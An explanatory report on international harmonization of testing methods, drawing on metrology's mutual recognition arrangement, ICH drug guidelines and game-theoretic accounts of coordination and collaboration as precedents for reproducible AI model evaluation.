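# Precedents for international harmonization of measurement and testing methods: metrology, medicines and greenhouse-gas inventories as guides for AI evaluation

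## What does it mean to harmonize a test, and what can that solve?

Countries or other bodies harmonize a test when they agree to use the same method, or methods they can show to be equivalent. Governments have harmonized how they measure mass and time, which studies a company runs before it sells a medicine, and how a country adds up its greenhouse-gas emissions. Most of these agreements carry no penalty for a government that departs from them. Since 2024, a group of governments has been attempting something similar for artificial intelligence, where two competent testers can get different numbers from the same system.

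In the first joint trial by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. One test, SQuAD2.0, asks questions about passages, including some that the passage cannot answer. The UK institute gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. The US institute refined its prompt, gave detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step before answering, and got 82.7. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that both institutes had followed the same broad strategy.

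Differences in grading also affected scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9, more than five points below the American one, although both institutes had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to how each institute's software extracted the final answer. After they aligned those settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, compared with 96.4 for the United States.

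Such gaps persisted after the pilot. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research organization Epoch AI found that prompt wording, settings and testing software all change a model's score. The choice of API provider, the company whose servers the tester uses to access the model, changed scores the most.

### Method, threshold and honesty

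Suppose a hospital decides to buy only models that score at least 80 on SQuAD2.0. Llama passes according to the American institute's score but fails according to the British institute's. The managers might ask whether the two institutes used the same method, and they did not. They might also ask whether 80 is the right threshold and whether each institute reported what it found.

Harmonization settles the question of method and leaves the other two open. Police forces in two countries can use the same type of breathalyzer while their parliaments set different limits for drivers, and an officer in either country can still write down a false reading. In AI testing, a developer could run an agreed test with ten different prompts and publish the best score as if it were the only one. The 2024 pilot gave nobody much reason to do that, because the institutes were comparing methods on an old benchmark,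 nothing depended on the score, and any outsider could download the model and rerun the test.

Governments can sometimes rely on each other's results without using identical methods. Under mutual recognition, countries accept tests, measurements or certificates produced in one another's territory. For example, a country that honors a foreign driving license recognizes the foreign driving test without adopting it. This depends on trust that the two tests are roughly equivalent, which usually requires some evidence.

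### What makes two results comparable

JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), written by a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, distinguishes two terms used in metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how close results are when the same people use the same procedure and equipment in the same place over a short time, as when a cook weighs one bag of flour five times on one kitchen scale. Reproducibility is how close results are when the place, people and equipment change, and possibly the procedure too, as when five cooks weigh the bag in five kitchens. The British institute could have rerun its own SQuAD2.0 test many times and got nearly the same score, so the difference between its score and the American one is a failure of reproducibility.

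Measurement uncertainty is a range within which the true value is expected to lie, with a stated level of confidence. A laboratory might report that a weight has a mass of 100.02 grams, plus or minus 0.05 grams, with 95% confidence. In the pilot, the UK institute reported a margin of 0.4 points for its SQuAD2.0 score, and the US institute reported 0.3 points for its own. Singapore gave no margin, and none of the three stated a level of confidence. Both margins are far smaller than the 9.4-point gap, so they did not account for the effect of changing the prompt.

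Part of the problem was what JCGM calls "definitional uncertainty," the uncertainty that remains because the definition of the thing measured contains only so much detail. Better technique cannot reduce it. "Llama's score on SQuAD2.0" is loosely defined in this sense because it doesn't specify which prompt the tester should use or how hard the tester should work on it. More runs would have narrowed each institute's margin but would not have brought the two scores together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the related criticism that common ways of analyzing benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

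Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures and predicts what they use it to predict. A bathroom scale may give the same reading every morning and still be a poor test of heart health. The institutes used SQuAD2.0 to study how readily a model makes up answers. Even if all three had obtained exactly 82.7, they would not have known from that score whether the model invents court cases when a lawyer asks it for precedents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the same group of governments issued under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes two kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a test captures the concept it is supposed to capture, and external validity concerns whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones.

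Under the same guidance, using "the same method" on different AI models does not always mean using the same prompt, though in the Network's view testers should always grade answers by the same criteria. The prompt should stay fixed when the aim is to learn how models respond to that particular prompt. A tester who wants to know the most that a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to each model, because a poor score on an unsuitable prompt reveals little about ability. Countries would then have to agree on how to search for a good prompt and how to record the search. Agreement on these points is at an early stage. In a call for comments that ran to March 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

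### Why an agreement on method can hold without policing

International-relations scholars have a theory of when governments keep agreements that nobody enforces. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Arthur Stein (1982) distinguished two situations in which states do better by deciding jointly than separately. In a coordination problem, each party gains from doing what the others do, so once they agree, they have little reason to depart from the agreement. In a collaboration problem, each party gains from breaking an agreement that the others keep, so the agreement needs monitoring or penalties.

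Take two countries, A and B, that must each choose a protocol for testing AI models. A developed protocol P and B developed protocol Q. If both use the same one, each can rely on the other's results and companies need to test only once. Each would rather the shared protocol were its own, because its staff know it and its software already runs it. With made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better, the choice looks like this:

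| | B uses protocol P | B uses protocol Q |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses protocol P** | A gets 4, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A uses protocol Q** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 4 |

Once both countries use P, either would lose by switching alone, because A's payoff would fall from 4 to 0 and B's from 3 to 1. The same is true if both use Q, with the roles reversed. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, and this game has two.

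Stein called agreements of this kind self-enforcing, meaning that a party that departs is immediately harmed by the departure itself, without anyone having to retaliate. His examples, in the version of the article reprinted in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), include a common railway gauge in Western Europe and the use of English between pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language. A pilot who ignored the language rule would gain nothing and might crash. Departures also tend to be public, because a dissatisfied country threatens to leave in order to get a different standard, and leaving secretly would not help it do so.

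Now suppose that both countries have adopted protocol P. Each uses it to test a model from its own leading company, and both models fail. The governments have promised each other to publish all results. Each can protect its company's sales by hiding the failure, but if both do so, buyers eventually stop believing any of the certificates.

| | B reports the failure | B conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports the failure** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
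| **A conceals it** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B reports, A gets 4 by concealing and 3 by reporting. If B conceals, A gets 2 by concealing and 1 by reporting. A gets one point more by concealing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both conceal and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had reported. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collaboration problem, and the shared protocol does not change it.

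Inspection can deter concealment. If an inspector catches concealment with probability *p*, and an offender who is caught loses *F* points, then concealing is worthwhile only while *p* × *F* is less than 1. With a penalty of 5, any chance of detection above one in five makes honesty the better choice. The penalty need not come from a court or a treaty. B might refuse to accept A's certificates in future, but B first has to discover the concealment. Stein therefore argues that agreements on collaboration must define cheating explicitly and make it observable, as the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do.

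A harmonized method helps with detection because a second laboratory can repeat the test and compare the results, but only if that laboratory has access to the model.

Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to scholars' habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He argued that coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas call for different institutions, and that the resulting arrangements differ in how stable and adaptable they are. A body designed to settle AI testing protocols may therefore be badly equipped to find out who is hiding results.

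### Whose standard?

The first table leaves open whether the countries end up with P or Q. Stephen Krasner (1991) focused on that choice in *Global Communications and National Power*, a study of broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite sensing. He found that states mostly quarreled over which of several workable arrangements to adopt, and that bargaining power largely decided the outcome. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased.

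Stein recognized part of this. At a road junction, a rule that lets Cadillacs go first and makes Volkswagens wait would prevent collisions as well as a rule that gives priority to whichever car comes from the right. Stein called the first kind of rule "coordination for the powerful".

The objection is compatible with the claim that coordination agreements enforce themselves, and Krasner accepts that all parties would have been worse off without common rules. But it shows that an agreement can enforce itself while giving one party little more than it would get by leaving. In the first table, B gets 3 under A's protocol and would get 1 by going back to its own. A could add requirements that favor its own companies until B's payoff fell to 1.1, and B would still have no reason to leave. Stability is therefore no evidence that a standard is fair, or even that it is a good test. B would leave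 if its payoff fell below 1. Stein describes something close to this in radio, where newer states that could not get a frequency came to prefer interference to a system that shut them out.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that hardly any real agreement belongs wholly to one type. States first bargain over terms and then have to make each other keep them. Fearon thinks very few agreements are largely self-enforcing, and he gives air traffic control guidelines as an exception. He adds that the two stages interact, because the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they will bargain over its terms.

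In testing, adopting a protocol is mostly coordination, while reporting results under it can be collaboration, and the same agreement may cover both. Using the protocol can also shift from coordination to collaboration. A laboratory may claim to follow protocol P but secretly adjust the prompt to raise a score, which gives it the benefits of the common standard without complying with it. Stein's argument that departures are public does not apply in that case.

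### Two meanings of "without enforcement"

Harmonization of test methods is often described as working without enforcement, which is broadly true between governments. A state that ignores an agreed method for testing drugs or counting emissions will rarely face sanctions from other states.

Domestic law can enforce harmonized testing methods on firms. The guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on how to test medicines, reach companies through national regulators, which can refuse to let a medicine onto the market. A weights-and-measures inspector can take a gas station to court over a pump that dispenses less fuel than it shows. AI has the beginnings of similar enforcement. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as the Network points out, requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.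 Companies sign the Code voluntarily, but it is meant to help them meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which provides for fines.

Domestic law constrains reporting much less when the reporter is a government. A country that reports its own emissions has no regulator above it, so any checks must come from other countries, international reviewers or independent scientists.

Metrology, medicines and emissions inventories are useful precedents for AI evaluation because they differ in how much anyone can gain from a false report. A national measurement laboratory usually gains little, but a drug company may have years of investment depending on a single trial, and a government may have promised voters and neighboring countries that emissions would fall. All three arrangements have also run for decades, long enough to show where agreeing on a method was enough and where someone also had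 to check the reports.

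## How do national measurement institutes show that they agree?

Seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in 1875. The treaty set up the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name) outside Paris. Article 6 required the Bureau to compare national measurement standards periodically with international prototypes. Kuanbayev (2026), in *CIPM MRA*, notes that 18 states received official copies of the prototype metre and kilogram after 1889. The Bureau had measured the copies against the originals and reported the differences. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, regard this as the first formal international comparison of mass and length standards.

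Common units define what a measurement means, but they don't show whether a laboratory measured correctly. Suppose a German laboratory certifies that a weight has a mass of 100.02 grams, plus or minus 0.05, and the owner ships it to Brazil. Brazilian inspectors use the same gram, but they still have to decide whether to trust the laboratory's stated uncertainty of 0.05 grams.

For most of the twentieth century, national measurement institutes had little evidence to show that they agreed. In *Practical Experience of the CIPM MRA*, Redgrave (2006), writing from inside the National Physical Laboratory, the British institute, reports that established institutes had compared their standards for decades, but often to validate new science. In 1999 only a minority of national institutes had formal quality systems, and the institutes had no consistent way of describing the services they sold.

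In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries and two international organizations signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement, drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). Participating institutes recognize one another's calibration certificates within limits that each institute declares and the others review. Redgrave points out that because institute directors signed it, the arrangement does not legally bind governments or regulators.

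It has grown a great deal since. In November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities*, the home page of the arrangement's public database, listed 262 participants, 1,290 key comparisons and 26,448 declared capabilities. According to Kuanbayev, the participating countries account for about 98% of the world's GDP.

### How an institute gets a capability recognized

A declared capability is a statement of what an institute can measure for an ordinary customer, over what range and with what uncertainty. For example, an institute might declare that it calibrates one-kilogram weights to within 30 micrograms. Before publishing that claim in the database, it needs technical evidence, a working quality system and the approval of its peers.

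The best evidence of agreement comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing and publish how far each result lies from an agreed reference value. One institute, the pilot, writes a protocol that specifies the quantity to measure, the procedure, the schedule and how to report uncertainty. An international committee of specialists approves the protocol. The pilot then sends an object, called the travelling standard, to each participant in turn. It also remeasures the object repeatedly to check for changes, because if a weight were scratched partway through the comparison, every later laboratory's result would look wrong.

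Each participant sends the pilot its result and a full calculation of its uncertainty. If a result looks like an outlier, BIPM's *WG-MRA Guidance Document GD-3* tells the pilot to contact that participant before drafting the report. This can catch typing errors, though it may also alert an institute before publication that its result stands out. All participants then review a first draft, which includes the proposed reference value and their own deviation from it. Once they agree, the specialist committee reviews a second draft, and the Bureau publishes the final report, which names every institute.

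Few institutes can join any one global comparison, so regional organizations run their own and link them to the global one through institutes that take part in both. If the linking institute's result was 5 micrograms above the global reference value, and another institute's result in the regional comparison was 3 micrograms above the linking institute's, the other institute's result is 8 micrograms above the global reference value, though each step adds uncertainty.

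A quality system is the set of written procedures, records and training that keeps results consistent when staff or equipment change. Institutes follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. They may hire an accreditation body to assess them, or they may declare their own compliance, which the regional organization then reviews. According to Redgrave, in the mid-2000s peers visited each institute in the Asia-Pacific region, while European institutes presented their systems to a forum of other institutes and had to show evidence of any corrections.

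BIPM's *Calibration and measurement capabilities in the context of the CIPM MRA* (2024) describes two stages of peer review for the declared capability itself. Experts from the institute's own region check the claim first. Other regions then have three weeks to say whether they will review it, and each sets its own deadline for finishing. If any region asks for changes, the institute revises the claim and the reviewing regions vote, with a single negative vote enough to block approval.

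Reviewers can accept evidence other than comparisons, including publications and reports of on-site assessments. They can also ask to visit the institute. The institute may refuse, but the review then stops until the two sides agree. If the capability is already in the database and they cannot agree on a visit within a year, the institute has to withdraw it.

### The arithmetic of a key comparison

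Suppose that each laboratory *i* reports a result *xᵢ* with standard uncertainty *uᵢ*, which is one standard deviation. The simplest common method combines the results into a weighted mean, in which a laboratory counts for more if its stated uncertainty is smaller:

*x*(ref) = Σ(*xᵢ* / *uᵢ*²) ÷ Σ(1 / *uᵢ*²)

The reference value has its own standard uncertainty, given by *u*²(ref) = 1 ÷ Σ(1 / *uᵢ*²).

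A laboratory's deviation from the reference value is *dᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *x*(ref). Metrologists call this deviation, taken together with its uncertainty, the laboratory's degree of equivalence. They normally give an expanded uncertainty, *U*, which is twice the standard uncertainty and corresponds to about 95% confidence. If the laboratories' errors are independent, then:

- *U*(*dᵢ*) = 2√(*uᵢ*² − *u*²(ref)) for a laboratory whose result went into the mean;
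- *U*(*dᵢ*) = 2√(*uᵢ*² + *u*²(ref)) for a laboratory whose result did not.

The minus sign appears because a laboratory that helps set the reference value pulls it toward its own result, so the errors in the two values are positively correlated.

A chi-squared test then checks whether the results scatter more than the stated uncertainties can explain. The analyst adds up *dᵢ*² / *uᵢ*² over all the laboratories and compares the total with a limit that depends on the number of laboratories. For three laboratories, the limit is 5.99. If all three had stated their uncertainties correctly and their errors were independent, the total would exceed 5.99 one time in twenty.

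Suppose laboratories A, B and C measure the same one-kilogram weight and find it heavier than one kilogram by 10, 14 and 30 micrograms, each with a standard uncertainty of 5 micrograms. Because the uncertainties are equal, the reference value is the plain average, 18 micrograms. The deviations from it are −8, −4 and +12 micrograms, so the chi-squared statistic is (64 + 16 + 144) ÷ 25 = 8.96, which is too high for the results to pass the consistency test.

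The analyst can then look for the largest group of laboratories that agree. The limit for a pair is 3.84. The score is 8.0 for A and C, 5.12 for B and C, and 0.32 for A and B, so only A and B pass. The reference value based on those two is 12. C now deviates from it by 18, with an expanded uncertainty of 2√(25 + 12.5), or 12.2.

| Laboratory | Reported offset (micrograms) | Deviation if all three set the reference (18) | Deviation if A and B set the reference (12) |
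|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 ± 8.2 | −2 ± 7.1 |
| B | 14 | −4 ± 8.2 | +2 ± 7.1 |
| C | 30 | +12 ± 8.2 | +18 ± 12.2 |

The arithmetic does not show that C is wrong, although C looks bad either way. A and B might both have calibrated their balances against weights from the same supplier, or left out the same correction for air buoyancy. They would then share an error, and the true offset could be close to 30. The test assumes that errors are independent, so it cannot detect an error that most of the laboratories share. A failed test shows that at least one laboratory has probably understated its uncertainty, but the reason for blaming C is that the other two laboratories agree with each other.

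The weighting creates another weakness, because a laboratory that overstates its precision pulls the reference value toward its own result. If C had claimed a standard uncertainty of 2 instead of 5, it would carry about three quarters of the weight, and the reference value for all three laboratories would rise from 18 to 25.6. The chi-squared test would catch this case, with a score of about 20, but it would miss some milder ones.

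Metrologists know about these problems and have proposed many ways of calculating reference values. *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2* (Possolo, 2021) explains changes to the comparison guidelines recommended by a task group on statistical methods. Analysts do drop outliers in practice. In a natural-gas comparison published in 2022 and described by Salzenstein and colleagues, they took a weighted mean of the largest consistent subset of results.

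Measuring the same quantity by different physical principles protects better against shared errors. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, the Planck constant. Some institutes realize it with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, and others by calculating the number of atoms in a silicon sphere. These methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In the first comparison under the new definition, reported in 2020, the reference value was 18.8 micrograms below the mass unit that the Bureau maintained with its working weights. In the next, it was 15.2 micrograms below. Each value had a standard uncertainty of about 7.5 micrograms, so the two agree well within their uncertainties.

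The Bureau uses these results to calculate an official "consensus value" of the kilogram. It reported that it had determined the third such value in 2025, after a comparison with ten participants, and that this value would be used from March 1, 2026.

Instruments can agree with each other and still be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. Those that measure ozone near the ground, for example, shine ultraviolet light through air and use a constant called the ozone cross section to convert the amount absorbed into a concentration. If they all used the same wrong value for this constant, comparing them would not reveal the error, so someone has to measure the constant separately. BIPM reported that monitoring networks worldwide were moving to a new value in 2025.

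### A disagreement about melting zinc

National institutes calibrate high-grade thermometers at fixed temperatures, such as the freezing point of zinc, about 420°C. *CCT WG-CMC Meeting* (Bojkovski, 2026) gives the results for 13 institutes that took part in CCT-K9, a key comparison at this temperature. Five institutes' results deviated from the reference value by more than the expanded uncertainty.

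| Institute | Deviation from reference (thousandths of a degree) | Expanded uncertainty in the comparison | Uncertainty declared in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSL (Netherlands) | +2.53 | 1.04 | 0.9 |
| NPL (United Kingdom) | −1.78 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PTB (Germany) | +1.69 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| NMIA (Australia) | −1.07 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| LNE-CNAM (France) | +1.01 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

The differences between these world-leading institutes are tiny. VSL and NPL disagreed by about four thousandths of a degree. But VSL had told its customers to expect an error of at most about 0.9 thousandths, and its deviation was nearly three times that.

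Under the Bureau's 2024 guidelines, an institute in VSL's position can increase the uncertainty it declares or show within six months that it has found and removed the cause of the discrepancy. Failing that, it can withdraw the capability temporarily or delete it.

After CCT-K9, the regional organizations ran additional comparisons and looked for sources of the differences. In May 2026 the thermometry group responsible for declared capabilities concluded that this work supported the existing capabilities, even though some results had been "problematic". The group also planned steps to prevent a repeat.

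How much reassurance this gives is debatable. A single comparison can mislead, since a travelling thermometer may drift or be damaged in transit. An institute that performs well in several later comparisons has a reasonable case for keeping its claim. But Bojkovski's summary gives no cause for the discrepancy, and the people who accepted the explanation came from the same community of institutes whose results were in question. The comparison forced an investigation and put the discrepancy on record, though it did not automatically change any institute's declared uncertainty.

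Elsewhere, comparisons have changed the uncertainties that laboratories claim. Salzenstein and colleagues describe a 2013 European pilot study of instruments that measure electric charge on airborne particles. Some laboratories deviated by more than their claimed uncertainties, which prompted a search for overlooked sources of error, such as electrical noise and faulty flow rates. In key comparisons in 2017 and 2024, many institutes measured more accurately and stated more realistic uncertainties.

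Repeating a comparison sometimes brings results closer together, but not always. When 19 institutes compared the cells they use to realize the triple point of water, a reference temperature just above freezing, the spread was almost half that of the previous round. In a comparison of lamp brightness across the spectrum, participants mostly claimed smaller uncertainties than in the round published in 2006, but their agreement did not obviously improve. Roughly 80% of results fell within 1% of the reference value in both rounds, though this is a coarse measure of agreement.

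### Suspending a declared capability

The Bureau's staff call a temporary withdrawal "greying out". The capability disappears from the public website but stays in the database, and the institute can ask for it to be reinstated after showing that it has solved the problem. A capability that isn't reinstated within five years is deleted. The institute is mainly responsible for withdrawing a claim that comparison results contradict, and its regional organization is supposed to monitor whether it does.

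Only a small share of capabilities is suspended at any one time. In *Report on the KCDB to the 44th Meeting of the JCRB*, Picard, Maniguet and Werhahn (2021) counted 445 suspended ("greyed-out") capabilities in August 2021, down from 513 six months earlier, compared with 25,887 published ones (about 1.7%). In thermometry, Bojkovski counted 33 in May 2026, compared with 3,126 published (about 1%). Those 33 included claims by institutes in India, the United States, Finland and Vietnam.

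These figures show that institutes use the procedure, including those in rich countries with long experience. They do not give the rate at which institutes fail their comparisons, because an institute may grey out a capability when a laboratory is moving or a specialist has left, and an institute that gets a bad result may widen its declared uncertainty and stay in the database.

The public website does not show customers that a capability is suspended. Since a 2025 update, however, outside programmers have been able to retrieve greyed-out and deleted entries through the database's software interface.

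States can also be expelled, but for failing to pay their contributions, not for measuring badly. A decision by CIPM (2019) refers to states losing their privileges or being excluded for non-payment. The committee made an exception for states that had tried to pay but whose transfers the Bureau's French banks had refused because of international sanctions.

### The cost of checking

By 2015 the arrangement's paperwork had become a burden, and institute directors asked for a review. A working group chaired by the president of the CIPM carried it out. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) called the arrangement a great success "by any measure" but said that the total effort must not rise further. At that point the database held more than 24,000 declared capabilities and almost 1,400 comparisons.

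Institutes created some of the work themselves by treating the number of capabilities they declared as a measure of success. The working group told them not to divide capabilities artificially, and recommended that they instead track what share of their services their declared capabilities covered. It also encouraged them to replace long lists of separate entries with equations or tables that give the uncertainty over a range.

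For comparisons that send one object from institute to institute, the group recommended a limit of about three participants per region, enough to link the regional comparisons to the global one. It wanted more institutes to share the job of pilot, which had fallen on a few well-equipped laboratories. It also proposed matching the depth of review to the risk, so that a routine claim might skip the second stage. The chemists had already discussed that idea and decided to keep full review in their field because not every region yet had the necessary expertise.

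The main reform was a new database, launched in October 2019, where institutes submit claims and reviewers comment on them. Claims had previously moved in batches, so one difficult claim could hold up the rest of its batch. Picard and colleagues found that the median time for review by other regions fell from 140 days in 2004–2019 to 63 days in 2021. BIPM's *CIPM MRA* (2022) reported that delays in completing key comparisons had halved and that six documents had replaced the previous collection of rules.

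The database's growth has also slowed. It had about 18,000 capabilities in April 2006, so it gained some 6,000 in the decade before the review and about 2,400 in the decade after. The working group's advice may have contributed to the slowdown, but many institutes had by then already declared most of what they do.

Reviewers are still overloaded, and some have stopped responding. In the year of reviews that Bojkovski summarizes, the regional organization for the Americas was asked to review 1,242 claims from other regions and never answered 716 of the requests. It reviewed 34% of the claims, compared with 87% for the Asia-Pacific organization and 19% for the Gulf organization. A region that misses the deadline for a claim loses its right to review it.

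If all the regions do this, nobody outside the institute's own region checks the claim. Yamazawa (2025), in *JCRB Report*, describes capabilities "slipping through" this way even after the database began adding three extra weeks when no region had answered. The first stage can also fail. Bojkovski reports that claims from the Americas went to other regions without a proper regional review because the person who wrote them had previously chaired the regional committee.

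Comparisons can stall for years. In 2026, about 100 were more than five years old and still unfinished. The arrangement's coordinating committee has been raising this problem since 2015. One thermometry comparison began its measurements in 2006 and still had only a first draft report in March 2026. The scientist in charge was due to retire that September and warned that the comparison might have to be abandoned. Results that old are weak evidence of what the participating institutes can do today.

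### Why the arrangement has lasted

Institutes stay in the arrangement mainly because they have more to gain from staying than from leaving. An institute in the database can offer customers certificates that are recognized abroad. Commercial laboratories that calibrate against its standards also benefit, because the Bureau encourages accreditation assessors to check the laboratories' claimed uncertainties against the institute's. An institute that left would lose these benefits, save some time and gain little else. This makes membership close to a coordination problem in Stein's sense.

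The arrangement also requires little of governments. A country can take part and still decide how much error to tolerate in a gas pump or a hospital scale. Disputes about what result is acceptable, often the ones with money or lives at stake, take place outside the arrangement.

Institutes have some incentive to understate their uncertainty, because a smaller declared uncertainty makes them look better and may attract customers. Redgrave warned in 2006 that declared capabilities could become a marketing tool. The rules counter this by making it easier to increase a declared uncertainty than to reduce it. An increase needs only confirmation from the chair of the institute's regional technical committee, while a reduction has to go through both stages of review again. An institute that finds that it declared too small an uncertainty can therefore correct its claim with little trouble or embarrassment.

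Several parts of the arrangement check an institute's claims against evidence it does not control. Other institutes measure the same object, and the published report names each participant and gives its deviation. A region that doubts a claim can block it, and peers can ask to see the laboratory. The institutes carry out these checks on each other, and no outside inspectorate oversees them.

Comparisons leave much to trust. The database holds about 13 declared capabilities for every comparison, key or supplementary. The 2016 review acknowledged that key comparisons test the principal techniques in a field and cannot directly support every service. Experts therefore have to judge what else a good result supports, a question they call "how far the light shines". In 2025, for example, Yamazawa's committee received an inquiry about what evidence should support claims for weights above 50 kilograms.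 Customers also have to trust that an institute takes as much care with their instruments as with a travelling standard, which it knows its peers will use to judge it.

These procedures are better at finding mistakes than fraud. An institute could report only the measurement it expected to be closest to the other institutes' results, much as an AI developer might publish only the best of ten scores, and the pilot would have no direct way of knowing. But the institute would be risking its reputation for a slightly better result in a technical report, and it would have to do the same again in the next comparison.

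## How did drug regulators come to accept the same tests?

National measurement institutes check one another by measuring the same object, but drug regulators mostly don't run tests themselves. A company that wants to sell a medicine tests it in laboratories, animals and people, then sends the results to the regulator in each market. The regulator decides whether the company ran the right tests and whether the medicine is good enough. In the 1980s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States often asked for different tests of the same product.

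The most urgent case, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication*, was stability studies. To find out how long a medicine lasts, a company stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and analyzes them at intervals over months or years. The three regions had different requirements for these studies, so a company that wanted to sell one tablet in all of them had to run several. Animal tests had the same problem. For example, each regulator had its own rules for reproductive toxicity studies, which look for damage to fertility and offspring.

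In April 1990, regulators and research-based drug companies from the three regions founded ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation. Its experts wrote nearly 30 guidelines in the first decade, and the total had reached 67 by 2021. Each guideline is labeled with a letter for its subject: Q for the quality of the product, S for safety studies in animals and laboratories, E for trials in people, and M for topics that span the other categories.

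### How a guideline is made

Any ICH member or observer can propose a topic, and the members choose among the proposals once a year. A working group then writes one paper on the problem and another on the likely costs and benefits of solving it. After that, a guideline goes through five steps:

1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document.
2. All members, including the industry associations, seek consensus on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
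3. Regulators ask for comments in their own countries, and the working group revises the draft.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own rules.

Much of the bargaining happens in person, at week-long meetings twice a year. ICH credits some of its success to after-hours talks and well-timed coffee breaks.

ICH is still working on stability testing, the most urgent subject in 1990. It issued a draft revision of its stability guideline, Q1, in April 2025. *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that ICH has since published the final version. National regulators can now begin the fifth step.

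Industry's formal power has shrunk. In 2012 ICH's steering committee gave regulators the final say over adopting guidelines, on the grounds that they are responsible for public health. Regulators can also outvote industry on which topics to take up, although by 2021 members had started every topic by consensus. Companies still help write the first drafts of guidelines. They know what each test costs and how often it produces useful results, but they also profit when regulators ask for fewer tests.

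In 2015, ICH became a nonprofit association under Swiss law, replaced "Conference" in its name with "Council," and opened to regulators from the rest of the world. It had 8 members and 2 observers that year. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) from Swissmedic, the Swiss drug regulator.

### Six months, nine months or twelve

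Before a company gives people a drug for long periods, it gives the drug to animals for months and looks for damage. Regulators want these studies in a rodent, usually the rat, and a non-rodent, often the dog. When the three regions compared their practices in 1991, they agreed that six months was long enough for rodents. Their requirements for non-rodents differed, and companies were running both six-month and 12-month studies on the same drug.

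Guideline S4 was meant to end this duplication. Its European version, the European Medicines Agency's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999), describes how the regulators reached a compromise. Each authority first reviewed studies of non-rodents to see whether a single duration would be suitable. The reviews identified 16 cases where the results at 6 and 12 months needed to be compared more closely, and regulators from the three regions examined these cases together.

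The cases did not settle the matter. In some, the extra six months had revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. For example, if one study used higher doses, a difference in results might not be due to duration. In a number of cases, damage was present by 12 months but not at 6. The regulators had "varying degrees of concern" about these cases and could not agree on what the findings meant for patients.

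They did agree that a nine-month study would have detected the late findings, or at least could have, so they settled on nine months for companies that want a single development plan for all three regions. Under the guideline, 12-month studies are usually unnecessary, and studies shorter than nine months may sometimes be enough.

The EU continued to accept six-month studies, as its directive on medicines allowed. The agreement still worked because a regulator who accepts a shorter study will also accept a longer one. A company that sells only in the EU can stop at six months, while one that wants to sell in all three markets can run a single nine-month study where it might previously have run two, totalling 18 months.

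So the regulators agreed on a method but not on what its findings meant. If dogs develop mild liver damage in the eighth month of a study, all three regulators will now see the same result. One might approve the drug with a warning, another might ask for regular blood tests in patients, and the third might refuse approval. Under S4, each regulator still makes that decision itself. If ICH had insisted on settling the clinical question first, companies might still be running both studies.

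Nine months was a defensible compromise that spared animals and money, but the scientific basis for it was thin. The regulators had compared results at 6 and 12 months, so they had to infer what a nine-month study would have shown. "Could have been detected" is also a weaker claim than "would have been detected". The 16 cases were the ones that seemed to need a closer look, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a shorter study would miss something in an ordinary drug.

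### Why regulators and companies follow guidelines that do not bind them

S4 describes itself as guidance that is "not legally binding," and a company may propose a different approach if it can justify it. Few companies have much reason to try, because they would have to persuade every regulator separately. If each regulator independently had a 90% chance of accepting an unusual study design, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 73% for three regulators (0.9³) and 35% for ten. A company that follows the guideline avoids most of that risk and can use one set of results in every market.

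National regulators can refuse to approve a drug, so a guideline that is voluntary for governments can be almost compulsory for a company that cannot make a better case for using different tests.

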